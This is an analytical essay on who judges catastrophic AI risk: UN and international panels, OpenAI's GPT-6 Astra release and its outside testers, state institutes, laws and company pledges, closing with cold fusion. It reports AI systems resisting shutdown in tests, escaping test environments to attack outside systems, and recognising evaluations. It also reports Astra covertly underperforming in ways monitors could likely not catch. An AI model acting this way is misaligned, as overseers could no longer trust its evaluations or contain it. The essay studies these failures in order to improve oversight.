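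The panel can't regulate anything, so the complaint about overreach applies more to what some of its supporters hope for than to its actual powers. The complaint about selection is stronger. Ukraine objected to the Russian member's links with a state-owned bank, but the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine couldn't reject that member alone and abstained. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. The lack of such rules had made the 1995 dispute hard to settle.

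### What the panel wrote about catastrophe

The panel's members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned for years about losing control of AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. Most of the report covers subjects such as languages, health care, schools, jobs and children's safety.

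On control, the panel worries most about AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. It writes that the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom, and that current oversight can't manage that risk adequately. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, so good scores may be unreliable. The panel concludes that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

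The panel's "may" could mean almost any probability. The panel doesn't define "catastrophic", doesn't say how confident it is in the claim, and never mentions human extinction. Its evidence is also uneven. It cites a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, to support the statement that methods for controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. The statement may well be true, but an eleven-year-old paper can't show how good today's methods are.

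The panel's job includes documenting disagreement, and it does this well on economics. It sets out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent in ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and explains which assumptions produce them. It doesn't do the same for loss of control, so a reader would not learn that some prominent researchers consider the danger remote. The panel states only, in a disclaimer, that the report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Its examples of questions on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions include jobs and AI-assisted pandemics, but not loss of control.

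The officials presenting the report went further than its text. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres told governments "Do not wait". Both remarks are about what to do, and the panel is not supposed to make such recommendations. Guterres made clear that the advice was his own, but anyone who heard only the launch could easily have mistaken it for a scientific finding.

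### The International AI Safety Report

A separate group had already examined many of the same questions. After the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked Bengio to chair an assessment of advanced AI, according to its *International AI Safety Report*. The report's first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers had the final say over the text, so no government could veto a sentence. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, provided the secretariat. The United States reportedly declined to back this edition.

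The International AI Safety Report treats loss of control more usefully than the UN panel does. It defines the term as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant areas, and it notes that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

| | Climate panel | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
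|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Two UN agencies, for weather and the environment | The UN General Assembly | Britain, after an international summit |
| Who sat | Scientists whom governments or observers nominated | 40 experts whom the Secretary-General recommended | Bengio and more than 100 experts |
| What they could see | Mostly published research | Existing research, with no right to companies' data | Existing research, with no right to companies' data |
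| Who could stop the work | Governments, not the panel | Governments and companies, not the panel | Governments and companies, not the authors |
| How the judgement held up | Later evidence strengthened the main findings | Too early to say | Recent incidents have tested it, without settling it |

The incidents in the last row involved AI models that broke out of poorly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). People seem to have regained control each time, so the incidents don't contradict the February judgement, but they make its reassuring half look less secure. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who is sceptical of existential risk from AI, blames engineering failures, according to The News' *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*.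 He may be right, but an engineering failure is one way people could lose control.

The two AI assessments are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the report at least six times. The panel may therefore have repeated any mistakes in the report.

### Is a bad number better than none?

Neither group gives a probability that AI will destroy humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that governments shouldn't base policy on such figures, because nobody has a sound way to produce them. Insurers can count past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no comparable laws to calculate from. That leaves only people's opinions, which are not measurements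 even when expressed as percentages.

No one can check who is good at forecasting human extinction. In a 2022 tournament, the typical AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while generalist forecasters with strong records put it at about 0.4 per cent. The first extinction would end any series of trials, and even 100 dangers of this kind might not show which group was right. If each had a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction, the chance of at least one extinction would be 95 per cent. At 0.4 per cent each, it would be about a third.

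The usual reply is what Bengio's two groups call the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may miss their chance to prevent the harm. This is a good argument against waiting for proof, but it doesn't make the probability estimates more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the risk is zero, and somebody could consistently hold that the probability is unknown and that waiting for certainty would be reckless.

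The main disagreement is over expensive or restrictive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes citizens a better reason for these than a contested guess, and they prefer steps that would help whatever the risk turns out to be, such as stronger cyber defences. People who fear extinction answer that such steps might not be enough. The evidence dilemma doesn't settle this disagreement, because it applies to almost any new technology.

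A panel could help by assessing the steps that would lead to a disaster, such as how often AI agents resist being shut down, how often testers miss deliberate deception, and how quickly people regain control after an AI escapes. Scientists can correct these estimates as new evidence appears, much as they used accelerator measurements to correct the assumptions about nitrogen fusion. If the panel reported only an overall probability of disaster, such as "about 3 per cent", later scientists would have no specific finding to correct.

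### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts judged how probable different levels of harm were over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

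The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safety measures in place, the experts still put five risks above 10 per cent and all 24 above 5 per cent.

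These numbers are alarming, but the threshold for "catastrophic" was far below existential. An outcome qualified if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million people are less than 0.02 per cent of humanity, and Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage. The scale also included harms that are hard to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, which Saeri and colleagues admit may be much worse than a million deaths. Two experts could therefore give the same rating while imagining very different events.

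The figures are also difficult to combine. Suppose that 18 risks each have a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the other six have 5 per cent, and all are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is then:

1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup> × 0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.89

Probably few of the experts would say that disaster is almost 90 per cent likely within five years. The categories overlap, which lowers the total, but the published figures don't show by how much. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. The figures are more useful for comparing AI risks, which was the purpose of the study.

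### Objections to copying the climate panel

The climate panel's assessment cycle is too slow for AI. According to the UN's AI panel, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, so a six-year assessment would span at least ten doublings. An annual report keeps up better but leaves less time for outside review. The IPCC's long cycle gives hundreds of outsiders time to find mistakes, while the UN's AI panel published first and plans to consult more widely afterwards.

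AI has no equivalent of the physics of greenhouse gases, which scientists had studied for over a century before the IPCC existed. Climate scientists can also take their own measurements of the atmosphere, while much of the best evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel criticises developers for testing their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel may have little choice, but it could explain how it allows for the bias.

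Critics also fear that governments will capture an AI panel, as Seitz accused them of doing to the IPCC. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that richer countries rejected any channel for government influence. As a result, no assembly of governments approves the panel's text. No assembly sets the panel's rules either, and the founding resolution barely mentions them, so the members have to write their own. Governments also didn't want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, but that office coordinates it anyway.

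Companies and donors could also have influence. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for big American technology companies. The panel lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, no conditions and no declarations of members' interests. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, so the UN presumably has those disclosures. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged close ties between the panel and people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding. But the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and it's hard to see why this panel shouldn't do the same.

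A single school of thought could also dominate a panel. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, reflecting the research interests of some prominent members, and says too little about present harms. The complaint about present harms is overstated, since many pages cover discrimination, surveillance and abuse. Their criticism of the method is stronger, because the panel doesn't explain how it chose its priorities.

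Bengio's other roles make this harder. In October he joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. He is entitled to campaign, and a co-chair with no opinions would probably know less about the subject. But neither LeCun nor Narayanan is on the panel, and a section on loss of control would be much harder to dismiss if one of them had helped write it.

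In a 2025 position paper, Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher at Stanford, argued that many bodies summarise evidence about AI but none works out what researchers agree on. He suggested that NeurIPS, one of the field's largest annual conferences, should lead that work and borrow methods from the IPCC. NeurIPS already has thousands of expert reviewers and doesn't need votes from governments.

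NeurIPS could survey AI researchers and publish the range of their opinions, but it would be a poor place to decide how dangerous their work is. Many of the people who publish there work for AI companies or hope to, and knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an expert on pandemics or power grids. Asilomar's plasmid panel also turned out to know little about epidemics. A panel with wider expertise could assess the evidence instead.

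Neither arrangement would give anyone the power to halt a dangerous project. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Such an agency would need inspectors as well as report writers, and the cooperation of the United States, which voted against a panel that only writes reports.

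## AI models: developers, state institutes and outside auditors

The international panels assess AI in general, and none decides whether a company may release a particular model. For the most capable models, the developer makes that decision, sometimes within weeks. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful example because the company announced many of its steps as it took them.

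### What OpenAI's threshold measures

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The policy sets levels of dangerous ability, including High and Critical, and ties safeguards to each. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

1. Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems.
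2. Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

This threshold concerns severe harm, not extinction. In the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The scenarios in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to financial systems that costs billions. Harm on the scale of that definition would fall well short of a global catastrophe, let alone the end of humanity. OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical, but it must apply stronger safeguards, and it decides whether they are strong enough.

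### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, put all Astra agents under automatic monitoring, and promised to have government agencies and some safety organisations test the model.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria also wrote that they "cannot rule out" a disaster, and they asked that nobody build the organism. OpenAI had already built Astra and intended to sell it, so it responded to the same doubt only by tightening controls. That was still a sensible way to handle inductive risk, since wrongly dismissing the danger would probably have done far more harm than a few weeks of unnecessary precautions.

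OpenAI also had a recent reason to be careful. In July, agents it was testing had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August.

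OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its experts had tested the model on a browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no hints. Astra broke into a less protected build of the browser after 29 hours and into the official version after 12 more. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

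Results from an outside tester, the private security company Irregular, were less clear-cut. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of Irregular's hardest challenges, and the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone with only those results might have rated Astra below Critical. OpenAI relied on the more alarming evidence, which is to its credit, although a "Critical" label also advertises how capable a product is.

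OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The standard version refuses advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers got access to more of the model's cyber abilities first, and vetted security teams were to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI was therefore willing to block some harmless requests to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one.

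Inside the company, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

### What the outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra separately. On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations Astra took harmful actions against targets outside its assigned task, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

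OpenAI had got better results for Astra in its own tests. It checked whether a model would try to break into off-limits systems when its assigned task was very hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that most reliably does what people intend. Both results can be true, because the tests put the model in different situations. But anyone who read only the company's announcement would have had a much more favourable impression of Astra.

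An important weakness of AISI's result is that Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and the institute couldn't tell how far this affected its behaviour. A model is less worrying if it attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, but it could do damage if it mistook a real target for a fake one. AISI notes that other companies' models had made that mistake in earlier incidents.

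OpenAI included a summary of AISI's findings in its system card and released the model. On 9 September it revised the card to clarify that observing no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in every setting.

The testers had very little time. Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception by AI models, had three days. Astra mentioned being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. AISI couldn't finish some of its tests of whether people can monitor Astra. Three days is very short for a model that took months to build, though the Office of Technology Assessment's pace would be far too slow here.

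A harder problem is that a model might hide what it can do. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform when told to, and could usually conceal this from the monitors. The company wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This hardly matters for cybersecurity, where Astra displayed the ability, but it matters more when a company concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of more powerful AI. That ability is much closer than cybersecurity to what people fear when they talk about losing control. There is no sign that Astra held back on those tests, but OpenAI's results suggest that its monitors might not have detected it if it had.

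*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that oversight depends on overseers being able to evaluate what they oversee. It compares AI models with the more than 1,250 AI medical devices that American regulators have authorised. Most of those devices do one narrow job, reviewers can still assess them, and the regulator can order a recall. As AI systems become more capable than the people checking them, Rost expects disclosure to help less, because a system may change its behaviour when it detects a test. Rost acknowledges that the paper's six cases can't show whether oversight struggles because the AI is too capable or because the institutions are too weak. For Astra, both explanations seem plausible. Giving testers more time would help with institutional weakness and wouldn't require new science.

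### The British and American institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States announced one with the same name that year. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, though neither institute could block a release.

Both institutes have since changed their names. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to serve as industry's main government contact for voluntary testing,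 assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules it considered burdensome.

Both institutes kept testing models after they were renamed. AISI still studies loss of control, and its report on Astra was unfavourable to OpenAI. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading American ones in cyber ability. But the Commerce Department now wants CAISI, a small office, both to test American companies' products and to protect those companies from foreign regulators. Those aims could conflict if CAISI found something seriously wrong with an American model.

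AISI is also part of the government it advises, within the science and technology department. The government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. This helps a worrying result reach the prime minister quickly. It also means a senior official at the institute works for a politician who may want AI companies to invest in Britain, though nobody has shown that this changed a finding.

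Testing AI models can itself be dangerous. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took harmful actions against outsiders during one of AISI's routine tests in summer 2026. AISI itself disclosed the incident and later described changes to the security of its test systems. Moving tests from a company to a government laboratory doesn't remove the risk of an escape, so someone needs to check a state institute's precautions too.

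### European and American law

The European Commission has more power than either institute. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the Commission and can send it a formal alert about a model that seems to pose a serious risk across the EU, but the panel can't order anything itself.

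The Commission doesn't approve models before they go on sale, so it would usually act after a release. That may be too late if someone has already used the model for an attack. Withdrawing a model also wouldn't prevent accidents during development, such as the internal test in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how American states have begun to write laws about AI auditors. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that will require large developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year, starting in 2028. California passed a bill in September under which the state will certify organisations that verify AI systems, but no developer has to use one. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state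 by 2029. The Illinois law could therefore affect developers more than California's bills, which deal with who is fit to do the checking.

An earlier California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Because the fines apply to commitments that companies write themselves, they give companies a reason to commit to little as well as a reason to comply.

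### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry had to improve its most powerful systems more slowly. He committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. If the companies keep that promise, the evaluators will see far more than Apollo could in three days. They could watch a model through training and talk to the people who built it.

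Outside evaluators would still depend on the company for access. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes have already begun over what evaluators may publish. Anthropic has turned to Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its commercial partner, to build up an evaluation business. An evaluator who wants to keep a large client may hesitate to publish a damaging report about it.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump followed up on 4 October by choosing Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is the director of national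 intelligence, as Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) notes. He can see classified information that no outside auditor can, but Trump, who wants American companies to win, can dismiss him.

| Who judges | How they get access | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Works inside the company | Advises the leadership, which decides |
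| Private testers such as Apollo and Irregular | The developer invites them | None |
| AISI and CAISI | Developers cooperate voluntarily | None |
| European Commission | Can demand documents and test models | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | State law requires the audit | Audit once a year, not before each release |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies have promised it | None promised |
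| Auditors under the White House accord | Companies have agreed to it | None in law |

Taxpayers fund the state institutes, while developers often hire and pay their private evaluators. AISI is therefore more financially independent than most private testers, but it too depends on companies for access. It published its own account of Astra, which not every tester can count on being able to do.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

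Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded partly out of concern about safety, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

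A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, it loses its influence and the world may be no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same trap, in which every company moves faster than any of them thinks wise. Anthropic also changed the policy openly, which is better than keeping a pledge it had privately decided to break.

But competitors were always going to exist, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic gave up the promise before it was tested in that situation. A company may assess the danger of its own model honestly and still be unable to act on the result, so better self-assessment wouldn't solve the problem without somebody to stop the competitors as well.

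OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 show that companies sometimes stop. The pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI imposed them while repairing its security after a public embarrassment. They are weak evidence of whether it would stop for a year if a rival were about to overtake it.

Stelling and her colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI had already found most such promises to be weak. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Some companies had weakened their commitments without explanation. Several also measured their risk against that of competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

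The scores assess companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a company with good practices could score poorly because its document is vague. The criteria also build on SaferAI's own earlier proposals. Anthropic received the highest score but dropped its best-known commitment a few months later, so even a good framework may not last.

### Checking the companies from outside

One popular remedy is the independent verification organisation, a licensed body of experts that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Connecticut is running a trial with up to five of them. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, licensed organisations would assess large developers every six months.

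Kalkar and colleagues support the idea but think that legislation is outpacing the design of the institutions. They want an intermediary to collect and distribute the money, to separate those who pay from those who evaluate. An evaluator's finding would apply only to one version of a system in one use, because a model that is safe for drafting emails may be unsafe for screening job applicants. They also argue that evaluators shouldn't choose which risks the government regulates. This would separate assessing risks from deciding what to do about them, much as Arthur Kantrowitz wanted his science court to do.

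There are several good objections to verification organisations.

- Nobody has agreed standards for testing frontier models, so a licence might certify little more than that an organisation followed its own methods.
- Few people can do the work, and many of them have ties to AI companies.
- A certificate for one version goes out of date when the developer changes the model, which happens often.
- An official stamp might make customers and politicians stop asking questions.

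Some of the authors may also have an interest in the outcome, because they work for organisations that evaluate AI. They cite polls showing strong public support for the concept, but one comes from Fathom, a group that campaigns for it. This doesn't make the idea a bad one, since financial auditing has similar conflicts of interest and few people would want companies' accounts to go unaudited.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each AI company to state publicly who inside it can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop the system that someone has used or tested. Companies could begin by publishing their answers. Contracts, and then law, would later establish an independent body to judge those answers and a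 supervisor with the power to stop a system.

OpenAI could give only part of such an answer for Astra. It can cite dates, test results and real pauses, but its system card attributes the final decision to "leadership" rather than to a named person, as Rosenbacke and colleagues would want.

Naming somebody also has dangers. A company could pick a scapegoat, or name its chief executive, which would tell people nothing new. The person might also avoid every difficult decision, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this last danger and argue that reviewers should judge whether the person weighed the evidence properly, not whether things turned out well.

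The proposed supervisor raises a bigger difficulty, because anyone who can stop a frontier model would be making a risk decision on behalf of the public, as Richard Posner's review board would have done, and would need some public authority to make it. A supervisor who could stop only one company would face the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. Publishing answers takes little effort and is worth doing, but Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot stop a model on its own.

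They support their gradual approach with fifty older mechanisms, including football referees and automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, and find that almost all began as a single rule. That is encouraging, but people remember the rules that developed into larger mechanisms. Many small rules probably never did, and a list of successes doesn't show how many.

### Two fears about politics

Many people who worry about AI fear that governments will weaken safety review to win a race. A government that regards a model as a strategic asset may not want to hear that it is dangerous. The United States has given good reason for this fear by turning its safety institute into a centre for innovation, voting against the UN's panel on AI, and settling for an accord that no court can enforce.

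Others fear that officials will use safety review to control companies or punish those they dislike. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) relays two remarks that help explain why. On 1 September Lutnick told Axios "we trust Anthropic", because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a "supply chain risk", a label the Pentagon had applied in March after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

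The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the government could use the models, so it wasn't a safety review. But both officials described a company as trustworthy or risky based on whether it had cooperated. Lutnick's department runs CAISI. If CAISI gained the power to license models, companies could reasonably wonder whether it had refused a license because of a test result or a political dispute.

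Safety rules can also protect established companies. OpenAI can afford an advisory group, several outside testers and constant monitoring, while a small competitor might not manage a single serious audit. The Illinois law partly avoids this problem by covering only large developers. OpenAI may also gain an advantage from restricting access, since it decides which security teams get Astra's strongest tools.

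Both fears could come true at once if a government went easy on favoured companies and was harsh with others. Weak review seems the more immediate problem in the United States, because neither CAISI nor the White House accord gives anyone the power to block a dangerous model. The risk of political control matters more when designing any body that gets such power. Officials could reduce that risk by setting the tests in advance, publishing the reasons for each decision, and keeping the testers out of government purchasing.

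### How the judgement on Astra has held up

OpenAI itself started the assessment of Astra, under a policy it had written. Its staff made the judgement, with help from testers it had invited. The staff could see everything the company knew about the model, while some of the testers had only a few days with it. Only OpenAI's leadership could have stopped the release, though the European Commission could have restricted the model in the EU afterwards.

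The Critical rating looks sound so far. Astra found real flaws in software, and the software's maintainers can check them. It is much harder to say whether OpenAI was right that the safeguards were sufficient. They are meant to prevent rare and severe attacks, so a few months without one would prove little, and after an attack investigators might be unable to tell whether Astra had helped.

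## Findings rejected by scientists or imposed by a state: cold fusion and Lysenko

People who distrust official reviews of science tend to cite cases in which experts dismissed an outsider who may have been right, or in which a government declared one theory true and punished anyone who doubted it. Either failure could ruin a body that judges existential risk, because its experts might dismiss a real warning or the government overseeing it might forbid one. Cold fusion is a disputed example of wrongful dismissal, and Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko is a much clearer example of a government imposing a theory.

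### The claim from Utah

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons held a press conference at the University of Utah to announce that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen. The current drove deuterium into an electrode of palladium, a metal that absorbs it. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. If they were right, the world had a new source of cheap, clean energy.

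Physicists had good reasons to doubt cold fusion. Fusion normally needs extreme heat and leaves traces such as neutrons. Ordinary deuterium fusion producing one watt of heat would release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill somebody who stood next to the apparatus for an hour. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, so either they had found a new kind of nuclear reaction or their measurements were wrong.

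Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the experiment, and most failed. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes the physicist David Goodstein, who thought the matter ended on 1 May, when his Caltech colleagues attacked the claim at a meeting in Baltimore. One of them, Nathan Lewis, objected that hot spots in the cell could distort the heat measurements, that the cell might store chemical energy and release it later, and that Fleischmann and Pons had run too few control experiments.

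The US energy secretary had asked for a review in April. His panel visited laboratories, held five public meetings and reported in November. It found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source, and noted that fusion at room temperature would require "an entirely new nuclear process". It opposed a special research programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for well-designed experiments. The physicist Norman Ramsey, one of its two chairmen, threatened to resign unless the panel added a milder preamble. His colleagues gave in, so the report includes a statement that nobody could yet prove or disprove every claim.

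The department held a second review in 2004. A third of the 18 reviewers found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing, and nearly all thought that agencies should consider individual proposals. Researchers in the field complained that funding was still as hard to get as before.

Starting in about 2015, Google spent $10 million on its own search for cold fusion, funding some 12 projects with about 30 researchers. It kept the work confidential until the researchers published in *Nature* in 2019. They had found no evidence of cold fusion, but they couldn't rule it out because they had struggled to get the palladium into the state in which believers expect fusion to happen.

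Public money followed in 2020, when the European Union awarded two cold fusion projects nearly €10 million between them. In 2022 ARPA-E, an American agency for high-risk energy research, launched a programme of about $10 million for eight projects. It asked the teams to look mainly for radiation, because errors in measuring heat are easy to make and hard to spot. It wanted one experiment that other laboratories could repeat on demand, or a decisive negative result.

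Google's search found no evidence of cold fusion, yet it helped bring about these grants. The EU's description of one project cites Google's involvement, and a Navy laboratory that began its own study also credited the *Nature* paper. Google's involvement seems to have made the research more respectable.

Messinger and two colleagues consider the early reports from the ARPA-E programme promising. Two of the three belong to a team that the programme funds, and they describe their history as "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased.

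### The reputation trap

Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argues that respectability mattered so much because of what he calls a reputation trap. Scientists who take a disreputable claim seriously lose standing themselves, so hardly anyone examines new evidence for it. Most scientists ignore that evidence because they think the subject is pseudoscience, and they think so because the early replications failed. They can therefore dismiss later results because of a judgement made in 1989.

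Some evidence suggests that the trap exists. In 1990 an editor at *Nature* wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* sent Rob Duncan, an expert on measuring energy, to inspect a laboratory in Israel. He expected to find nothing and came back convinced that the excess heat was real. A prominent professor then telephoned him in a rage and refused to go through the data, which might have shown whether Duncan was wrong.

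Price suggests that anyone should be willing to look at a claim like cold fusion if it has a 5 per cent chance of being true, because ignoring a real source of clean energy could delay progress on climate change by decades. He thinks the chance that cold fusion is real is well above 5 per cent.

Price expects warnings to fall into the same trap. An unfamiliar catastrophe is rare and hard to study, so people who warn of one have to speculate, which makes them sound like cranks. When he was helping plan the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, he told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of the risks they wanted to study looked "a bit flakey". They hoped to lend those subjects Cambridge's reputation. In 2017 the centre invited researchers who felt they had met this problem, in fields including AI risk, nanotechnology, geoengineering and cold fusion.

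AI risk has since become respectable enough for a United Nations panel to write about catastrophic outcomes. Nobody had to demonstrate a catastrophe first, though researchers did find worrying behaviour in tests, and it helped that famous computer scientists took up the subject. A claim's standing can affect whether it gets a hearing, but an assessor cannot judge from that standing whether the claim is true.

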